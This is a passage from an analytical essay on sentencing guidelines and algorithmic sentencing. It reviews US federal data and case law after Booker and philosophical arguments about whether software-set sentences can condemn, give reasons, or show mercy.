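Judges kept using the sentencing guidelines after *Booker* made them advisory. The share of sentences within the guideline range had already fallen a long way while the guidelines were binding, mostly because prosecutors asked for lower sentences for defendants who gave them information or pleaded guilty quickly. It rose again after Congress told appeal courts in 2003 to examine departures more strictly. After *Booker*, it fell by about ten percentage points in the first year, then declined slowly for nearly a decade.

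Changes in the mix of cases explain much of the later movement in the share of sentences within the guideline range. Immigration cases are usually short and routine, and judges stayed within the range in 69.8 per cent of them in 2025. Across all other cases, the share was about 40 per cent, and in drug trafficking it was 29 per cent. When immigration prosecutions dropped during the pandemic, the overall share dropped too, which could happen even if no judge's view of the guidelines had changed.

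The same caution applies to the newest figure. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* (2026), 59.1 per cent of sentences imposed between October 2025 and March 2026 fell within the guideline range. Fast-track pleas, which the old system would have counted as departures, account for five of those percentage points, and immigration cases made up 40.9 per cent of the caseload. Outside immigration, about 43 per cent of sentences were within the range, so the apparent rise of nearly eight points shrinks to less than three.

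A better measure of judges' independence is how often they go below the range without the prosecutor's support. They did so in about 5 per cent of cases in the months before the Supreme Court first cast doubt on the guidelines in 2004, and in 18.6 per cent in 2025. Prosecutors had proposed or agreed to the lower sentence in another 25.2 per cent of cases in 2025, and 4.8 per cent of sentences were above the range. Judges now go below the range on their own far more often, but in roughly three cases out of four they still impose either a sentence within the range or a lower one that the prosecutor supports. Some judges would have chosen the same sentence without the guidelines, but it is impossible to tell from these figures which ones.

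### Did sentences come to depend more on the judge?

Sentences came to depend more on which judge imposed them, according to the best studies. In *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010), Ryan Scott examined the federal court in Boston and found that the judge's effect on sentence length had doubled since *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. He could compare judges who drew cases from the same pool, but he studied only one courthouse with about ten judges, so a couple of unusual judges could have moved the result.

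Crystal Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) covers most of the country. She linked sentencing records to judges' names and again relied on random assignment within courthouses. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average served 2.8 months longer, and after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, 5.9 months longer. The noise variance that comes from some judges being generally harsher therefore rose more than fourfold, from about 7.8 to 34.8, because it is the square of those figures.

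The Supreme Court first called the guidelines advisory, then nearly three years later told appeal courts to defer to sentencing judges. Both studies found the larger change after the second decision. Appeals therefore seem to have kept judges' sentences similar at least as much as the wording of the rule did. If a country made a sentencing program "non-binding" but let appeal courts overturn most departures from it, its judges' sentences might differ very little.

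The Commission reached a similar conclusion in 2019 after comparing judges in 30 cities. In most of them, a defendant's sentence depended increasingly on which judge in the courthouse was assigned the case. Differences between districts are larger but harder to interpret. In the first half of fiscal 2026, judges in the Western District of Texas sentenced above the guideline range in 13.1 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent in the neighbouring Southern District. The Western District produced 44 per cent of the country's above-range sentences. Both districts border Mexico and hear thousands of immigration cases, but their prosecutors may bring different kinds of immigration cases, so the gap cannot be attributed to the judges alone.

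These studies also don't show that sentences got worse. If half the judges in a courthouse reject the crack ratio and half follow it, disparity rises, but some defendants are better off. Whether the increase is bad depends on how much equality matters when the usual sentence may be wrong, which is the question Ryberg raises.

### The influence of an advisory range

In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an advisory formula changes sentences. When Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud, the guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months. By the time he was sentenced, the Commission had raised the range to 70 to 87 months, and the judge used the new range and imposed 70. The Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government argued that the new range was not such a law because it was only advice, and the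 judge could have imposed 70 months under the old range too.

Five justices sided with Peugh. The majority said that the duties *Gall* had kept, together with the presumption on appeal in favour of sentences within the range, make the guidelines "the lodestone of sentencing". It also cited Commission data showing that actual sentences rise and fall with the range. It concluded that a higher range created a real risk of a higher sentence. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that guidelines without legal force influence judges only by persuasion, which does not count as punishment.

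Thomas had a point about the data. When the Commission raises a range, it usually does so because people have come to see the crime as more serious, and judges may give longer sentences because they share that opinion. Calculation errors are better evidence of the guidelines' influence because they change the range without any change in opinion about the crime. Saul Molina-Martinez, who had re-entered the country unlawfully, should have had a range of 70 to 87 months. The court put him in the wrong criminal history category, which gave a range of 77 to 96 months, and sentenced him to 77, the bottom of that range. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that such an error will usually be enough to show a reasonable chance that the sentence would have been different without it.

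In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied errors in the worksheets that officials fill in for judges in Maryland, where the guidelines are voluntary. When an error raised or lowered the recommended sentence, the actual sentence tended to move the same way. This is close to the ideal experiment, which would change the recommendation while keeping the case the same. But errors may be more common in complicated cases, and an official who thinks an offender deserves leniency may lower the recommendation on purpose.

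Yang's data suggest that habit matters as well. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never worked under binding guidelines, followed the range less closely than those who had. If habit explains the difference, part of the guidelines' influence in the early years after *Booker* was left over from the binding period and will fade as older judges retire. The duty to start from the range will remain, however. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* still calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. Most risk scores come with no such duty, and judges often set them aside.

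### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The guidelines are public rules, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission is responsible for them. Its *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025) describes it as an independent agency within the judicial branch, with seven voting members. According to its *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2025), the Commission published proposed changes in January and February 2025, held public hearings in February and March, and sent the final text to Congress on 30 April, six months before it took effect. Congress can block an amendment during that time. A defence lawyer who thinks the crack ratio is wrong can find it, quote it and argue against it, as Kimbrough's did. Judges might trust a secret formula like COMPAS's less than the guidelines, or follow it more because they could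 not see its mistakes.

*Booker* also gives less support to human sentencing than its result suggests. The Court objected to judges finding facts that a jury should have found. It did not hold that an offender has a right to a judge's moral judgment, and a binding formula would have survived under the remedy Justice Stevens proposed. A legislature could satisfy *Booker* by having juries find every fact that raised the sentence, and leave the judge nothing to decide. Stith and Cabranes would object to that system as strongly as to the old one.

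Prosecutors' choices limit the judge whether the guidelines are binding or advisory. If the robber showed a gun, the prosecutor can charge only the robbery and let the gun raise the offence level, which gives a range of 41 to 51 months after a guilty plea. Or the prosecutor can add a separate charge of brandishing a firearm during a violent crime. That adds at least seven years to the robbery sentence, so the total becomes 108 to 114 months for the same conduct. The judge may now go below the guideline range for the robbery but cannot reduce the seven years.

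In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi followed federal cases from arrest to sentence. Black men received sentences about 10 per cent longer than white men arrested for similar conduct. Prosecutors brought charges with mandatory minimums against Black men more often, which explained at least half of the gap. Starr and Rehavi found no sign that *Booker* had widened the gap, but they compared cases from shortly before and after the ruling, so they would have missed a slow change over the following years.

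In plea agreements, lawyers often settle the charge, and some of the facts that determine the offence level, before the judge consults the sentencing table. Of the 25,598 cases from the first half of fiscal 2026 for which the Commission analysed the type of plea, about 60 per cent involved a plea agreement and only 2.3 per cent had gone to trial.

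## What does it take for a sentence to be the judge's own?

Stith and Cabranes complained, in effect, that under the federal guidelines judges no longer owned the sentences they announced. A judge owns a sentence if they reached it by their own reasoning and can answer for it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything valuable is lost without this ownership, since the offender may serve the same time either way.

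### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

In *Justice by Algorithm* (2023), the philosopher Isaac Taylor compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy considers everything relevant to a case and works out the sentence herself. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR and always imposes the sentence it recommends, without forming a view of his own. ProTRACTOR is as good as Judy at finding the right sentence.

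Taylor accepts that few real judges, if any, behave like Joe. He makes the program as good as Judy so that nobody can object to Joe's sentences themselves. If both judges give the carer 14 months, the only difference is how they arrived at the figure. Taylor thinks that Judy's sentence condemns the theft and Joe's does not. His argument has four steps:

1. A sentence should condemn the offence, which means stating publicly how wrong it was.
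2. A sentence condemns only if it expresses the judgment of someone with standing to speak for the community.
3. Joe's sentences do not express Joe's judgment.
4. So Joe's sentences do not condemn, unless they express the judgment of someone else who has that standing.

### How a sentence condemns

The idea that punishment condemns owes most to a 1965 essay by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. He asked how punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket. *Punishment as Language* quotes part of his answer, that punishment is "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". A driver who gets a parking ticket loses only money, while a thief who spends a week in prison also has to live with the court's public disapproval. The philosopher Nathan Hanna notes that Feinberg's definition of legal punishment includes both the hard treatment,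 such as the week in prison, and the disapproval.

Feinberg thought condemnation does several things that hard treatment alone cannot. It allows a state to disown an act, shows that the law is in force, and clears innocent people, such as the employer's other carers, of suspicion. It also keeps the community from seeming to accept the crime. If the court did not condemn the theft, the employer might reasonably conclude that other people did not much care how carers treat those who depend on them.

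Condemnation also comes in degrees. The philosopher Robert Nozick described the message of punishment as "this is how wrong what you did was". Taylor applies this to the hearing. If a judge gives the carer a sentence near the maximum and explains that the carer showed no remorse, the judge is saying that this theft was worse than others of its kind.

Critics of Feinberg reply that a state could condemn people without locking them up, by making a public statement. Taylor avoids this objection because he doesn't use condemnation to justify prison. He thinks that if the court is going to imprison the carer for some other good reason, such as deterrence, we can still welcome the condemnation that comes with the hearing. But he seems too quick to assume that this condemnation does little harm. Feinberg thought that public condemnation could greatly increase an offender's suffering, so it needs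 some justification of its own.

### Attributability and accountability

Joe signs the order that sends the carer to prison, so in one sense he is responsible for it. Taylor needs a narrower sense, which he takes from the philosopher Gary Watson. As Levy summarises in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Watson distinguishes attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value. Someone is accountable for an action if other people can fairly impose sanctions on them for it.

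Suppose ProTRACTOR has a racial bias that nobody could have discovered. Joe's sentences will be biased even if he is not, so they don't express his values. We can ask him to justify his decision to rely on the program, but he has no answer of his own if the carer asks why the sentence is 14 months and not 9. Taylor therefore says Joe's sentences are not attributable to him. Taylor leaves accountability aside because people disagree about it. Most people would blame Joe for unjust sentences if he knew the program was unreliable, but their intuitions differ about whether to blame him for an occasional mistake by a good program.

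Some philosophers doubt there are two kinds of responsibility here. They think being responsible for an action always means being open to a demand to justify it. Taylor's argument is still fairly strong even if they are right, because Joe can justify using the program but cannot justify the particular sentence.

Joe's legal freedom to reject a recommendation does not make the sentence his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes an example by Harry Frankfurt that helps explain why. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Another man, Black, is ready to make him do it if he wavers, but never has to. Frankfurt thought Jones was responsible even though he could not have done otherwise, and philosophers still argue about whether the example works.

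A court could have its own version of Black. Suppose the court's managers would secretly replace any sentence other than the recommended 14 months, and a judge who doesn't know this studies the carer's case and settles on 14. The sentence seems to be the judge's own, although the judge could not have changed it. Joe's sentence, by contrast, isn't his own, even though he could have changed it at any time. Taylor says that control requires both the power and the willingness to decide. If Frankfurt is right, ownership depends mainly on the willingness. The judge still needs the power because the next offender may deserve a sentence the managers would replace.

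It follows that a judge can agree with the software in every case and still own every sentence.

### Who has to be in control?

Taylor borrows his solution from the debate about autonomous weapons, where diplomats and researchers say that people must keep "meaningful human control". They say "meaningful" because a veto gives little control to a commander who lacks the time, knowledge or confidence to use it. Taylor considers three versions of this principle for sentencing.

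Meaningful judicial control requires the judge to control each sentence. The judge may look at a recommendation, but must understand the reasons for it and decide whether they are good ones. Taylor thinks courts may find this hard. Companies may keep their formulas secret, as Northpointe does with COMPAS, and a program that matched Judy might be too complicated for most judges to follow. Even judges who understood the program might trust it too much.

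Meaningful human control requires only that some person controls the sentence, and that person could be a programmer. If a programmer writes a rule that adds 6 months for breach of trust, such as a carer's theft from an employer, the program's sentences express a view about betrayal. People who see two thieves get different sentences can work out which theft is treated as worse. But a programmer at a private company has no standing to condemn anyone on the community's behalf. Many people may privately sympathise with the carer's employer, but that does not show that the community as a whole takes the employer's rights seriously.

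Taylor therefore settles on meaningful public control, which requires the people in control to act for the political community. Judges can do this, and so can officials at a public agency that designs the software. The table applies his principles to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Judicial control | Human control | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge understands a recommendation and decides whether to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
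| Public officials write a formula that binds judges | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company writes a formula without public direction, and judges always follow it | No | Yes | No |
| A program learns a formula that nobody can explain, and judges always follow it | No | No | No |

The second row shows that Taylor's argument does not require a judge to decide the sentence. The US federal guidelines came close to meeting his test even when judges had to follow them, because a public commission chose and published the numbers. Thomsen's proposed program would also come close if public officials wrote its rules. Anyone who thinks the carer's sentence must come from the judge at the hearing needs a further argument.

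Taylor would let private companies take part, but only under strict government specifications. He wonders why a government would hire a company if officials already knew in such detail what they wanted. He rejects the idea that citizens are responsible for a program's sentences simply because it follows widely shared views about crime, since a community could owe compensation for a program's mistakes without having made the decisions itself.

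The Malaysian program is a harder case, because a state-owned company built it but past sentences probably determined how much weight it gave each fact. Judges passed those sentences on the community's behalf, but they were judging other people. Taylor would presumably want officials to find out what the program had learned and decide whether they agreed with it.

Taylor's argument for public control has a gap. He says Joe doesn't own the carer's sentence because Joe made only one general decision, to follow the program. But officials who wrote a program would also have made only general decisions, and would never have heard of the carer. Taylor could reply that their decisions had moral content. An official who adds 6 months for breach of trust has judged how much worse betrayal makes a theft, while Joe has judged only that the program is reliable.

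This reply works for a short formula but less well for a long one whose weights depend on one another, because nobody can have considered every combination of answers. Some of the resulting sentences would surprise the officials who wrote the rules, and it is hard to see whose judgment those sentences would express.

A government may also lack the standing to condemn. The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that a state loses this standing if it is complicit in the crimes it punishes, and he suspects that this is true of the United States. He thinks such a state should use punishment only to contain violent crime, without claiming moral superiority. Taylor argues that even this state would still lose something by hiring a company to set its sentences, because hypocrisy is easier to see when public officials have to make the decisions themselves.

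### Does the sentence need to condemn?

In a 2024 reply to Taylor, Jesper Ryberg doubts that the sentencing process needs to condemn anyone. Taylor says that condemnation has good effects, such as supporting the victim's self-respect, but gives no evidence that condemnation at sentencing produces them. These effects might already come from the conviction, which Shelby sees as the stage that condemns, or from the punishment itself. Even if condemnation at sentencing adds something, faster and more consistent sentences might be worth more.

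Other people value condemnation because they think offenders deserve it, whatever its effects. Ryberg argues that they don't need Judy either. If an offender deserves the condemnation that two years in prison conveys, the court can deliver it by imposing two years.

The conviction probably achieves much by clearing the employer's other carers and confirming that the employer was the victim of a crime. But a conviction for theft is the same whether the thief betrayed an employer or picked a stranger's pocket, so it cannot show how wrong the theft was. As Ryberg says, the length of the sentence can, because 18 months expresses stronger disapproval than 9.

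However, the length can only express this if the court chose it in a way that connects it to the seriousness of the crime. Suppose the court spun a wheel and it stopped at 18. The carer would serve 18 months, but nobody could sensibly take this to mean that the theft was twice as bad as one that received 9. Ryberg says that Taylor gives no argument that the process matters to what the punishment expresses. The wheel example is such an argument, but it does not help Taylor much against ProTRACTOR, because a good formula also connects sentences to seriousness.

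The wheel is more of a problem for software that mixes blame with risk. If a program adds 4 months because the carer is young and seems likely to steal again, those months have nothing to do with how bad the theft was, but the employer and the public may still take the total as a measure of its seriousness. Where the law allows a judge to add time for risk, the judge can at least say so in court.

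### Can Joe condemn anyone?

Ryberg then grants that sentencing should condemn and asks why Joe fails to do it. Suppose both judges tell an offender that he did wrong and will go to prison for a year. The offender, the victim and the public hear the same words. Nobody can see everything that went on in Judy's mind, so the objection that nobody can see how ProTRACTOR arrived at a year would apply to her too.

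Taylor also says that Joe's sentences imply no negative attitude on his part. Skillen, in *How to Say Things with Walls* (1980), accepted that "expression" sums up much of what lies behind punishment, but the word can refer to what judges feel, what they believe, or what other people take a sentence to mean. Ryberg is right that feelings cannot be essential, because judges deal with many petty thefts without much emotion and sometimes pity the offender. Joe, on the other hand, may be furious with a man whose trial he has just heard.

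Taylor's argument is stronger if he puts it in terms of beliefs and reasons. Judy believes that the theft deserves 14 months because of the betrayal, the repayment and the earlier conviction. Joe may believe it too, the way people believe a thermometer reading, but his only reason is that the program is usually right.

Ryberg answers that a judge can condemn without having personal reasons for the sentence. Some countries fix the fine for shoplifting goods within a certain price range. A judge who tells a shoplifter "this was wrong of you" and imposes the set $100 fine seems to condemn the theft, although the judge did not choose the amount. Many American judges opposed three-strikes laws, which require very long sentences for some repeat offenders. It would be strange to say that, because they disagreed with the law, those judges failed to condemn the people they sentenced.

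The fixed fine is the weaker example, because a small standard fine is close to what Feinberg called a mere penalty. A three-strikes sentence is clearly a punishment, and it refutes the claim that condemnation must reflect the judge's own values. Ryberg suspects Taylor is inconsistent about this, since Taylor also says public agents should follow the community's values. But neither example refutes the principle of public control, because elected lawmakers chose the fine and the long sentence, so people with standing to speak for the community had decided how severely to treat these crimes.

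Ryberg also asks why Joe would lose his standing by following a program. He still holds the office, and judges often pass sentences the public dislikes without ceasing to represent it. Joe does keep his standing, but standing is not enough by itself. An ambassador still has the standing to speak for her government when she reads out a statement that nobody there wrote or approved, but she has not told anyone what her government thinks. Joe would be in her position if no public official had approved the program's rules, but if officials had written them, he would be more like an ambassador reading out her government's real statement.

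Ryberg's last argument is an analogy. A president apologises to a minority the state has mistreated and promises compensation. The right amount is hard to calculate, so officials leave it to an algorithm, which gives the figure they would eventually have reached themselves. Everyone involved accepts the apology as sincere. Ryberg finds it very hard to believe that using the algorithm has spoiled the apology, even if a private company developed the software, and he sees no reason to treat Joe's case differently.

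The apology probably does survive, but the case differs from sentencing. Compensation measures what the victims lost, and the president has already said what the state did wrong and how much it regrets that. In a criminal sentence, the judge uses the number itself to express how wrong the offence was. A closer comparison would be a president who asked software how serious the mistreatment had been and read out the answer without thinking about it. The victims would have good reason to doubt that apology, even if the answer was correct.

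The analogy suggests that judges could safely leave some parts of a sentence to software. If a program worked out monthly repayments from the carer's income, the carer would still owe 4,000, and no one would think the judge had stopped condemning the theft.

Condemnation therefore gives the state a reason to have public officials choose and understand the rules that determine sentences, but little reason to insist that the judge be the one who does so.

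### The dignity of the judicial office

Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), base another argument on the purpose of judges. They distinguish the dignity that every human being has from the dignity of judicial office. No technology can reduce human dignity, although people can fail to respect it. The dignity of the office is the respect owed to judges because of their role, and it can rise or fall with how they perform that role.

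In one of their examples, a stranger spits near the feet of Cynthia, an appeal judge walking to lunch. He doesn't know she is a judge, so he insults her as a person without affecting her standing as a judge. A judge who takes bribes or is repeatedly incompetent does damage that standing.

Tamez and Symons argue that judges earn much of their standing by giving reasons, and that relying on AI could erode it. Judges cannot explain a recommendation if they don't know how the software produced it. They may also lose the ability to reason well without help. Research on education suggests this can happen to students who hand over their thinking to AI. Judges who regularly use the software may also lose the respect of their colleagues, whose opinion matters to them.

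Tamez and Symons also think that software cannot replace a trusted colleague. A judge with a difficult case may ask another judge for advice, who may argue back until the first judge has properly reconsidered. Tamez and Symons call this collegial pushback, and they think it works only when it comes from a person whose authority the judge respects. A chatbot can now argue back too, and some judges may find its arguments useful. But a judge can close the program without the embarrassment that might come from ignoring a colleague.

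Courts already tolerate some decisions without reasons. Juries deliberate in secret, and judges do not explain every ruling. Tamez and Symons reply that in those cases the procedure is trustworthy and we can identify the people responsible for the decision. The distinction is fair, but it weakens their emphasis on reasons, because a court could test a program thoroughly and name an official responsible for it.

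Some of their worries apply only to certain tools. They say that risk tools tie judges to retribution, which is odd because a COMPAS score doesn't measure what an offender deserves. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but Joe could still forget how to sentence while following a formula he had once understood perfectly.

The most serious difficulty is that respect for judges is not obviously worth protecting for its own sake. Tamez and Symons accept that it may sometimes be good for a social role to lose dignity. They consider the objection that fairer sentences and fewer prisoners would be worth some loss of status for judges, and answer mainly that present tools don't offer large enough benefits and that people need to be able to question decisions. The answer about benefits may well be right today, but it would not apply to a program as good as Judy.

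Tamez and Symons's argument is more persuasive if the loss of dignity harms people other than judges. They think opaque decisions would reduce public trust in courts and make people less willing to accept judgments that go against them. This prediction is plausible, but they do not test it. People might also trust a court more if its sentences stopped depending on which judge they got. Reasons matter to defendants too, who may have a claim to an explanation whatever the public thinks.

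### Blame without control

If Joe's sentences are not really his, people may still blame him for them. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines how this happens in other automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

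Elish describes the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water, and the managers had known for weeks about a fault in the pipes. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

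The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, is closer to Joe's situation. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but news reports focused on the pilots. Elish cites research showing that people's skills fade when automation takes over. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, so they had little practice at flying by hand when they had to take control in an emergency.

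American aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flight the software controls. Courts that use sentencing software have similar rules. When Malaysia's Chief Justice says magistrates are "not bound" by the program, he is also saying they are responsible for whatever sentence results.

Suppose a program recommends a community sentence for a man it rates as low risk, the magistrate agrees, and a month later he attacks someone. Reporters can name the magistrate, while the company behind the program can keep its formula secret and point out that the magistrate was free to disagree. In Watson's terms, the public holds the magistrate accountable for a decision that may not be attributable to the magistrate. A magistrate who rejects a high-risk rating before an attack might face even more criticism, which is a good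 reason to follow the program next time.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. A sentencing program's errors would rarely be so clear, because people disagree about what the right sentence is.

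Judges also have advantages that the Air France pilots lacked. They can adjourn a case, question the offender and ask for more documents. Joe had every opportunity to think about the carer and chose not to, so it would be fair to blame him. It would be less fair to blame a magistrate who has four and a half minutes for each case and no way of finding out how the program works.

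## Does an automated sentence fail to respect the person sentenced?

Taylor's argument and Tamez and Symons's concern the judge, but another common objection concerns the offender. On this view, if software fixes the carer's sentence, the state treats the carer as an object to be processed, even if 14 months is exactly right. People usually express this in terms of dignity, but they can mean quite different things by it. They may mean that the carer should have a hearing before someone who can understand what the carer says, or that the court owes the carer reasons and a chance to answer them. Some writers think the judge must be a person who could one day stand in the same dock, and others think a sentence must leave room for mercy. Either a program or a judge could meet some of these demands and fail others.

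In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that dignity was once the high standing of nobles, and that modern law has extended it to everyone. In his view, courts respect this dignity largely through their procedures. He contrasts applying a law to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, which has no point of view for officials to consider. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote his view that law treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" about how a rule applies to them.

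### A hearing before someone who understands

In American federal courts, the judge must address the offender personally and invite them to speak before passing sentence. This right, called allocution, comes from English common law. As early as 1689, an English court reversed a judgment because the trial court had not asked the defendant whether he had anything to say. People accused of serious crimes then usually had no lawyer, and many faced death, so allocution was their last chance to raise a legal obstacle to the sentence, such as a pardon.

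Defence lawyers can now raise those obstacles, but in *Green v. United States* (1961) the US Supreme Court still saw a need for allocution. It said that the best lawyer may not be able to speak for a defendant as the defendant might "with halting eloquence, speak for himself". Green still lost, because the transcript did not show whether the trial judge had addressed the invitation to speak to him or to his lawyer.

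Mark Bennett, a federal judge, and Ira Robbins, a law professor, surveyed federal trial judges about allocution for a 2014 article. The judges said it did not usually have a large influence on the sentence, but most of them wanted to keep it. This suggests that they valued allocution for more than the information it supplies. A court could get that information from a written statement, and it could give the same statement to a program.

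The philosopher Antony Duff argues in *Trials and Punishments* (1986) and later work that punishment should be a form of communication. Communication, unlike mere expression, needs another person who can understand and respond. On his view, a court that condemns the theft should be trying to bring the carer to see why it was wrong and to make amends. Duff points out that courts will not try a defendant who cannot understand the proceedings, even when the evidence is overwhelming. That rule would be hard to explain if a trial were only a way to find out who did what.

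Duff's argument extends fairly naturally to software, though he was not writing about it. If the exchange fails when the defendant cannot understand the court, it seems to fail too when software that cannot understand the defendant decides the sentence.

It is uncertain how much force this objection has against a modern language model. A model could ask the carer when the wages stopped and propose a different sentence based on the answer. Some busy magistrates would not do this. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model understands anything. The objection is clearer in the case of an apology. A carer who apologises in court is apologising to the community as well as to the employer, and the judge can receive the apology as the community's representative. A program could rate the apology for sincerity, but it is not a member of the community that the carer has wronged.

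Having a magistrate listen while the software decides would do little to solve this if nothing the carer said could affect the outcome. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also discuss, thought that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and arguments. In his view, anything that makes their participation meaningless destroys the integrity of the process.

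So this part of the dignity argument requires a listener who understands and whose understanding can change the sentence, but it doesn't strictly require that listener to choose the number of months. If a judge hears the carer, decides that the remorse is genuine and enters "yes" on a calculator's form, the judge's understanding can still affect the sentence, though only through the questions on the form.

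### Reasons and the chance to answer them

Duff thinks that a court must try to persuade the offender, while leaving them free to remain unpersuaded. The court therefore owes the carer a justification for the sentence, not just a description of how the software produced it. A guideline calculator can show that it added 4 months for the earlier conviction, but if the carer's lawyer asks why an old conviction should count for that much when the carer had gone unpaid for three months, its output doesn't include a reason.

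In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a right for individuals to contest AI decisions, modelled on the due process that American law already requires of officials. They think recent American proposals have focused too much on regulating whole systems in advance. At sentencing, the remedy would depend on what has gone wrong. If the form records someone else's conviction, a clerk can correct it and run the program again. If the form has no box for unpaid wages, the carer needs someone with the power to depart from the program's figure.

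An offender can be given a chance to respond but little information to base a response on, as happened in the first Malaysian hearing. The magistrate invited Moinol's lawyer to comment on the program's recommendation, but nobody had explained the figures to him.

A language model can generate reasons for a prison term and respond to a lawyer's objections indefinitely, but those reasons may have little to do with how it produced the term. The same model might generate an equally fluent defense of 9 months or 14. Judges' stated reasons can also be unreliable, as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggested, but they commit the court because later lawyers can ask it to stand by them. A court would have to decide whether it stood by a model's reasons before anyone could hold it to them.

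The right to reasons counts strongly against secret formulas such as COMPAS's, but less strongly against a published formula if a person with real authority reviews any sentence the offender disputes. A judge would then still consider the carer's case if the carer asked, and offenders who accepted the program's sentence would never see a judge.

### A judge who could be in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for an objection to automated judging that would hold even if machines made better decisions than people. They expect arguments about human accuracy to weaken as technology improves. They rely instead on role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be vulnerable to such decisions themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could be on trial next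 year, with the neighbour on the jury. This gives judgment what they call a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and it means that citizens judge one another as equals.

Jury trials are their main example. They add, half-jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

Applied to sentencing, the argument supports having a judge who is an ordinary member of the community and subject to the same law. A program cannot be imprisoned or suffer the other consequences of a conviction. The argument does not depend on the judge sympathising with the carer, although a person who can imagine being sentenced may well be more careful about sentencing others.

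One difficulty is that the reversal is often very unlikely. A magistrate with a good salary will probably never be tempted to take cash from an employer's account, and she and the carer may find each other's lives equally hard to imagine. Sometimes the reversal is legally impossible. In English law, only a mother can commit infanticide, but few people think that a male judge lacks the standing to sentence her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that he is still subject to the rest of the criminal law. That is true, but it makes the requirement rather weak.

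Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes the deeper objection that role-reversibility is valuable because it serves other aims, which a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, one reason to make judges live under the law they apply is to stop a ruling group from imposing burdens that it will never bear. A program has no interests of its own to protect and belongs to no such group, so human judges may need to be role-reversible for reasons that don't apply to machines.

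The people behind the program still have interests. If legislators or officials write the formula, they can be sentenced under it, so there is still some reversibility when they decide that breach of trust adds 6 months to a sentence. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want reversibility at the hearing as well. That matters only if an equal has to judge the carer's particular conduct, rather than just make the rule, and their argument is most persuasive when a rule leaves a great deal to judgment.

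### Can a program show mercy?

Suppose the carer's daughter has perhaps a year to live. This doesn't reduce the carer's blame for the theft or make another theft less likely. A judge might still impose a community sentence so that the two of them can spend the year together.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) extend their earlier argument to mercy. They trace ideas about mercy through ancient philosophy, including Aristotle and Seneca, and argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. They think a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

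There is a good case for the last claim. If the designers wrote a rule that subtracts 14 months when an offender's child is dying, every such offender would be entitled to the reduction, but people normally think of mercy as something an offender can ask for but not demand. A program that granted reductions at random would create no entitlement, but nobody would call that mercy either, because the offender's situation would not have moved anyone.

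In *The Compassionate Computer*, a chapter in a collection on sentencing and AI, Netanel Dagan and Shmuel Baron make what they call a preliminary attempt to fit mercy into algorithmic sentencing. They distinguish "justice" mercy from "pure" mercy, and also separate types of algorithm. In the usual sense of these terms, justice mercy corrects a rule that would be too harsh in a particular case, bringing the sentence closer to what the offender deserves. Pure mercy is leniency beyond what the offender deserves.

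Designers could build in a good deal of justice mercy. They could reduce sentences for offenders with serious illnesses, for instance, or have the program identify unusual cases and send them to a judge. But they could not correct an injustice they had failed to foresee. A language model might notice one, but the court would have to decide how much freedom to give the model to depart from the rules.

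Pure mercy is harder to automate and also harder to defend. The American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raised this problem in the 1980s. If a judge has a good reason to spare this carer, the same reason seems to apply to every offender with a dying child, and a fair judge would spare them all. If the judge has no such reason, other offenders can complain of favouritism. The judges in Slovenia who gave such different sentences for the same case may all have thought they were showing the right amount of mercy.

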